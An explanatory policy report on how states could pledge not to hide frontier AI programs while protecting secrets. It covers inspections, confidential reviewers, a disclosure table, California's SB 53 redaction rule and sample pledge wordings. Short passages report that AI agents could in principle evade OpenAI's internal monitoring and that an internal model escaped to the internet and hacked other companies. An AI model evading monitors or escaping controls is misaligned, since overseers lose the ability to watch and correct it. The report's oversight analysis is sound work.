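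Inspectors could use interviews to extract secrets. A foreign inspector who asks an engineer why one training run took longer than another may be looking for a violation or for a technique to copy. The two sides could agree on the questions beforehand and limit them to who worked where, on which declared project and with how many chips. A government security officer could sit in to stop answers that would reveal secrets. But an engineer is unlikely to expose a hidden program in front of that officer, so a private channel for whistleblowers is still necessary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends keeping it nonpublic and narrow in scope, which would let staff report an undeclared training run without describing how it works.

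### How much doubt to accept

None of these methods can prove that a hidden program does not exist, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls the negotiations over a full ban on nuclear tests in early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, but neither number came from scientific analysis. The talks failed for this and other reasons, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

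Daley fears a vicious circle in AI. A state restricts inspections because it is afraid of spies, and the restrictions leave more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement, who can always imagine another way to cheat, use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increases the fear of spies. This is a plausible extension of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, though Daley has no AI agreement to test it on. He suggests that scientists from both sides test equipment together before their governments fix their positions. Experts did this for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took them two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

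His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every large training run in advance, which is close to a mutual non-secrecy pledge. He thinks such a deal makes sense only if neither government expects a small lead to bring lasting dominance. If the leading country did expect that, it would lose its best chance at it by giving warning. Inspectors would also have to find an undeclared run before it finished, because afterward they might be too late to stop anyone from copying the model.

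### Reviewers with confidential access

A state can show its secrets to a few trusted people instead of publishing them or building new devices. AI companies tried this in 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The reviewers worked from the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

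The public could not have learned this from the published report, so the case is good evidence that confidential access can correct an overly favorable public account. But METR's reviewers saw only what Anthropic had written down. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion but could not search its systems for anything the report omitted. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

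*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a deeper test, in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks in July and August studying the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents for misalignment. They read internal code and documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), they had an escort on site and their laptops "never left the premises."

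The two nonprofits that reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system estimated that 75 to 94 percent of agent traffic from its strongest models was eligible for monitoring, and found that agents could in principle evade the system. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a shorter account that left out the details of the most serious flaw, which was reasonable because an attacker or a misaligned agent could have used them. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the nonprofits have not verified this. The review described the system as of July 21, so a state that relied on this kind of access would need to invite the reviewers back after each major change.

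Reviewers who are given more access may be able to publish less of what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which might help competitors. METR had secured the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew where they had to trust METR's judgment.

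Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR acknowledges the ties, though its criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that they have not made it timid. Gyges is right about authority, because METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas bank supervisors have legal powers.

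A rival state would have stronger doubts. Chinese officials have little reason to believe an American nonprofit that the American government picked and cleared, and could prosecute for saying too much. Washington would not give a Chinese official free access to its training code. The two governments could appoint a joint panel, perhaps with experts from neutral countries. As Daley suggests, the panel could protect its methods but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. It could question staff about undeclared work and witness chip counts without reading any code. For claims that depend on the code, the rival would have to trust the declaring state's reviewers or wait for a device that both sides had tested.

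## Which secrets a pledge can leave in place

Inspectors and reviewers can check only what a state has agreed to declare. A non-secrecy pledge must therefore list the facts the state will make public, and the program's security officials will want that list to be short.

### Two tests for each secret

Officials who draw up the list could ask two questions about each kind of information:

- Would hiding it make theft or sabotage materially harder?
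- Would hiding it let a secret program exist despite the pledge?

The word "materially" matters because rivals can often learn a fact in some other way. A state gains little by refusing to confirm that a building exists when anyone can see it in a satellite image.

The state can keep information secret if doing so protects the program and could not conceal another one, but it should publish information whose secrecy would mainly help to conceal a program. Where secrecy would do both, officials can publish a rough version and show the exact one to cleared reviewers. No published source appears to have applied these tests, so the answers below are original analysis, and a security official could reasonably dispute some of them.

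| Information | Would hiding it make theft or sabotage harder? | Could it hide a secret program? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Slightly, until rivals find out | Yes | Publish |
| Sponsor | Slightly | Yes | Publish, including companies that do the training |
| Purpose | Hardly | Yes | Publish in general terms |
| Scale | Slightly | Yes | Publish a range; exact figures to reviewers |
| Sites | Yes, for sabotage | Yes | Publish the number and country; addresses to reviewers |
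| Staff | Yes | Hardly | Publish the leaders and a headcount |
| Capability | Somewhat | Partly | Publish broad results once the weights are secure |
| Incidents | Yes, until engineers fix the flaw | Sometimes | Publish a summary after the repair |
| Security design | Yes | No | Withhold |
| Training data | Yes | Hardly | Withhold; publish the broad types |
| Methods | Yes | No | Withhold for a limited time |
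| Weights | Yes | No | Withhold |

A state can withhold the weights, the methods, the training data and the security design, which are what a thief would most want. A rival can know that the program exists, who runs it and roughly how big it is without seeing any of its code.

Training data may deserve as much protection as the methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public model designs and public data collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 threshold, so the ratio may differ at the frontier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data.

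The two tests leave out accountability. Once engineers have fixed the flaw behind a safety incident, neither test gives a strong reason to disclose the incident, but the people it put at risk still have a claim to know. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes an incident in which OpenAI's controls failed to stop an internal model from reaching the open internet and hacking other companies. The paper reports that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose it. The table therefore includes slightly more disclosure of incidents than the tests require.

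### When a computing total reveals efficiency

The scale of a program tells a rival much more if the rival also knows how good the resulting model is. Suppose a program declares that it used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model, and the model does as well on public tests as a rival's model that took 10^27. The rival can divide one figure by the other:

10^27 ÷ (2 × 10^26) = 5.

The program's methods and data are apparently five times as efficient as the rival's. The rival still doesn't know how the program did it, but it now knows there is something worth stealing. If the efficiency ratio jumps from one model to the next, the rival's spies also know roughly when the discovery happened.

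The calculation is less precise than it looks. Epoch AI finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a 60-fold yearly gain by averaging the data one way and a 16-fold gain by taking the median. Its forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent confidence interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Comparing two particular models should be easier than measuring a whole industry's progress, but a model that does well on public tests may be weaker at other work.

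A state can make the result even less precise by declaring a range. If the program says only that it used between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, its advantage could be anything from nothing to tenfold. But a wide range is also less reassuring. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, tenfold growth takes about 17 months, so the rival could not tell whether the program was level with it or more than a year ahead.

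A range from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 seems a fair compromise. It covers about eight months of growth and puts the efficiency advantage between 3.3 and 10. Reviewers would need the exact total to check whether the program's chips had time left over for an undeclared model.

### Calls to publish what developers learn

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist disclosed the company's record of pretraining loss, which a cautious security officer would have withheld (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand," but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer published his own company's figures in return, noting that developers rarely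 share such data (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

This is slight evidence that one side can disclose first and still get something in return. But the two companies work under the same government and had both called for shared safety measures, so a rival state might not respond the same way.

The loss figures reveal no methods, and competitors can't easily compare them with their own. OpenAI measured its loss on text from its own codebase, which outsiders don't have. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), a blog post that urges every developer to publish its scores, also notes that scores are hard to compare between companies because training data and the way models divide up text differ.

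Outsiders still learned a good deal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster. A LessWrong commenter then combined the curve with public remarks by OpenAI's president and industry gossip (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, applied two years of accumulated research to a model that appeared around March, and then trained larger models in quick succession. The commenter does not claim to be certain. A foreign intelligence agency with intercepted messages could presumably write a better account.

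Fist and colleagues want companies to publish much more, including how they divide computing between tasks, how far their internal models lead their public ones, and how much of their progress comes from better algorithms or data. They think leading developers in the United States and China already understand most of the general science, so publishing it would not change who is ahead. They would not publish "cutting-edge breakthroughs," especially ones that foreign companies don't know about, and think some sensitive information should go only to the government. They oppose a legal duty to publish scientific findings and would limit mandatory disclosure to risk management and related matters.

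The exception is sensible but hard to apply, because a developer often cannot tell which of its methods its rivals lack and has an interest in calling every method a breakthrough.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks AI companies for data on their algorithmic progress, so that outsiders can judge whether AI is about to improve itself very rapidly through better software alone. Some methods help only in large training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by four in a run of 10^25 operations.

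That example also shows how publication could help a competitor. A rival that had tested the technique on a small model would have seen a 10 percent gain and might have dropped it. If the developer published each technique's gain at each scale, the rival would know to try again and save itself a very expensive experiment. The developer could instead publish the combined gain from all its techniques at each scale, without naming them. Outsiders could still follow the overall pace of progress, which is what they most need to judge the danger.

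### A breakthrough that is also news

Suppose a state program discovers a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual computing. Thieves would have an obvious reason to steal the method. Other governments would also badly want to know about it, because the program can now do the work of one ten times its size. If the state says nothing, its earlier declaration of scale will still be true but will mislead those governments about what the program can do.

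The state can report that its models have become much more capable for the same amount of computing without explaining how. The report would still help rivals by showing that such a gain is possible, much as OpenAI's first reasoning model showed DeepSeek where to look. But a rival that knows a tenfold gain is possible still has a great deal of work to do to achieve it.

The state should not keep the explanation secret forever, because its value will fade. If rivals make training g times as efficient each year by other means, they will make up a factor of ten in

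12 ÷ log₁₀(g) months.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source of the estimate | Time to make up a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | Compute halving every eight months, 2012 to 2023 | 27 months |
| 10-fold | Fist and colleagues ("10x per year or more") | 12 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI's higher average | 7 months |

A renewable one-year limit would suit the middle estimate. Renewal should require officials to show that rivals still don't have the method.

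This arrangement works badly for a breakthrough that lets AI do nearly all AI research by itself. Keeping it secret for a year could decide which country leads permanently, and merely announcing it could provoke sabotage. Rivals would also have the strongest reason to want a warning. The best option is probably to give the program a fixed period, such as 30 days, to secure its weights, and then require it to announce what the model can do. However the pledge is worded, a government that expected to win outright within those 30 days would have little reason to keep it.

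### Addresses

Disclosing a site's address helps saboteurs, but if a pledge lets a state keep sites secret, the state could run an undeclared program at one of them. The largest sites are easier to handle because rivals will find them anyway. The state can confirm their addresses and keep secret what outsiders can't see, such as the internal layout, the backup power and which building contains the weights.

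For smaller or less conspicuous sites, the state could instead make a sealed list. It would hash each site's address together with a long random number and publish only the hash. If a rival later found a suspicious building, the state could reveal the address and random number for that entry, and anyone could confirm that the site had been on the list from the start. Without the random number, a rival could hash the address of every large data center and look for matches. Arms control researchers have proposed a similar sealed list for nuclear weapons.

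A rival could abuse this system by asking about every data center in the country, since each answer would show whether that building mattered. The state could allow, say, five questions a year and require some evidence for the suspicion behind each one. Cleared reviewers could hold the full list and check it against the program's electricity bills and chip purchases.

### A classified version of a public model

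Governments often adapt commercial models for secret work. An intelligence agency might take a model that anyone can use, train it further on classified reports and run it on an isolated network. A pledge has to specify whether this counts as a hidden frontier program.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any that the developer adds after the original training. If a pledge copied that definition, an agency that spent an afternoon adjusting a frontier model would have to declare the result. Officials would have to declare dozens of minor variants, and each declaration might reveal what an intelligence agency was working on.

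Counting the training compute the state adds would be more practical. If the public model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and the agency's extra training took 10^24, the addition is 0.2 percent, and one general statement that the government adapts commercial models for classified use would be enough. If the extra training took 10^26 operations, or 20 percent of the original, the agency has done its own frontier development and should declare it.

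Extra computing is an imperfect guide to which versions of a model the state should declare, because a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards or make it much better at one dangerous task. The state should therefore also declare any version that is clearly more capable than the public model at something like hacking or AI research, regardless of how much extra computing it used. The declaration could describe it as "a more capable version for national security use" without saying which agency runs it.

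### Keeping the words and breaking the promise

A state could also follow the text of a pledge while defeating its purpose. The easiest way is to hide a powerful model in a compartment of a declared program, which would not require lying about the program's existence. To prevent this, the pledge should cover each large training run, whatever the government calls the organization responsible.

Officials could also move the work to a private company. A ministry that pays for a model through an ordinary-looking cloud contract can truthfully say that it operates no frontier program. Existing rules for companies would not necessarily reveal the work. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the voluntary accord six companies signed with the White House in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. That description includes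 no obligation for a company to disclose what it builds for the government.

SB 53 has a similar gap. Large developers must send a state office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government." A company could argue that a model it trained for the Pentagon did not belong in the summary. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, and contractors might be the people who notice such a project.

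A pledge that covered all work the state "funds" would be too broad, because a government that buys subscriptions from every leading developer helps to fund them all. The pledge could instead cover payments made to train a particular model, and any case where officials choose the model's purpose or control who may use it.

The vaguest way to withhold information is to cite "security" in answer to any question. Under American rules, officials may not classify information to conceal wrongdoing, but outsiders can't check whether officials are complying when the only reason given is one word. A state that answers every question about scale, sponsor and purpose this way has not meaningfully declared its program.

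Deception is a related danger. Fist and colleagues want intelligence agencies to help AI companies "track and mislead" industrial spies, and planting false documents is an obvious way to mislead them. A program can reasonably do that inside its own network. But it cannot put false figures in its public declaration to confuse the same spies, because the declaration would then be worthless to everyone else. The pledge should explicitly rule this out.

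### What California's redaction rule offers

SB 53 offers a workable way to keep developers from using secrecy as a blanket excuse for withholding information. Large developers must publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must report the results of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. But they must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

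Under a blanket rule, for example, a state program could publish a safety report with two blank pages marked "national security." Under a rule like California's, it would have to write something like, "Two pages describe situations in which the monitoring system fails to detect a model's actions. Publishing them would help an attacker avoid detection." An attacker would learn very little from the second version, but the public would learn that the monitoring has known weaknesses, and a legislator could ask the next year whether engineers have fixed them.

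The five-year rule lets an investigator compare the explanation with the original text. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company that invents a reason for a redaction therefore takes a legal risk. But the maximum civil penalty is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. According to the legislature's analysis, it is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill.

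The rule has weaknesses that a state could exploit more easily than a company. The developer decides how fully it can explain a redaction given its own security concerns, and no outsider has to approve the redaction before publication. ZwillGen, a law firm, warns companies to avoid "excessive redaction that may undercut their disclosures' efficacy," but this is advice, not a legal limit. The developer must keep the unredacted original for five years, but the law sets no date for releasing it.

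Lawmakers also narrowed SB 53's disclosure requirements during negotiations. An earlier version would have made developers publish risk assessments for models they use only internally. The final law instead requires confidential summaries, which only officials with a specific need to know may read. For a state program, which might never release its most important models, the same change would remove most of what the public could learn about safety.

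A pledge could adopt California's rule and strengthen it in two ways. First, each redaction could have an expiry date suited to its subject: a few weeks after the repair for a software flaw, a year for a training method, and the life of the building for its alarm layout. The weights would stay secret for as long as anyone could misuse them. Second, cleared reviewers could read the original and publish how many redactions they considered unjustified. Confidential review has already corrected one overly favorable public account. The reviewers' task here would be narrower, because they would only judge whether the hidden text matches the stated reason.

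Someone other than the program's director should appoint these reviewers. The state's attorney general can act against a company that abuses SB 53, but there might be no one to hold a government to its own pledge. The legislature could make each year's funding depend on receiving the reviewers' count, which would give officials a reason to cooperate even when the count was embarrassing.

### One program under two pledges

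Suppose a ministry announces an AI program for scientific research, with 100,000 chips at a known site. Over 90 days it uses 80,000 of them to train a science model. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. A compartment of 60 people uses the other 20,000 chips to train a separate hacking model with 6.2 × 10^25 operations. The ministry also pays a company to train a general model with 4 × 10^26 operations, and an army unit adapts the science model using another 10^24 operations.

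A narrow pledge might read: "The government will not conceal the existence of any frontier AI program it operates." A broad pledge might require the government to declare, before training begins, every frontier model that it trains or pays someone else to train. This pledge would define a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 operations to train or matches the best declared model at a dangerous task. The government would have to disclose the sponsor, purpose and approximate scale, report serious incidents, and explain whatever it withheld.

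| Part of the program | Narrow pledge | Broad pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Science model | Government declares the program | Government declares the model, its sponsor, purpose and scale |
| Hacking model | Can stay hidden inside the declared program | Government must declare it if its hacking ability matches the best declared model's |
| Company's model | Can stay hidden, because the company operates it | Government must declare it |
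| Army's version | Can stay hidden | A general statement is enough, unless it is clearly more capable |
| A model escapes onto the internet | No duty to report | Reviewers hear at once; the public gets a summary after the repair |
| Weights, methods and security design | Secret | Secret |

The ministry could keep the narrow pledge and still conceal two of the three models it had paid to train from scratch, including the largest. The broad pledge would require it to reveal more, but it could still protect the assets a thief wants most.

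A computing threshold alone would miss the hacking model. Its training uses 6.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^26, but if the compartment's methods are five times as efficient as the usual ones, it is equivalent to a model trained by the usual methods with 3.1 × 10^26. The ability test would catch it, but only after training, when the team could measure its abilities. The ministry could therefore stay silent during the most important months without breaking any rule. Requiring a declaration whenever a team sets out to match the best declared model would close some of that gap, but the team's intentions are hard to prove.

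The broad wording has drawbacks. Foreign recruiters would learn that the company's engineers work on a state project, and some of its foreign customers might leave. Saboteurs would get several months' notice of each large run. Officials would have to decide repeatedly whether an adapted model was "clearly more capable," and they would sometimes be wrong. A cautious government might refuse to sign at all, in which case the narrow pledge would be better than no pledge.

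Most of these drawbacks come from how much the government has to disclose about each model, so a pledge could cover many models and require few details about each. A one-page declaration giving a model's sponsor, general purpose and a range for its scale would give a thief almost no help. If the government will accept only one addition to the narrow wording, the pledge should also cover work inside companies, because most frontier training already happens there.
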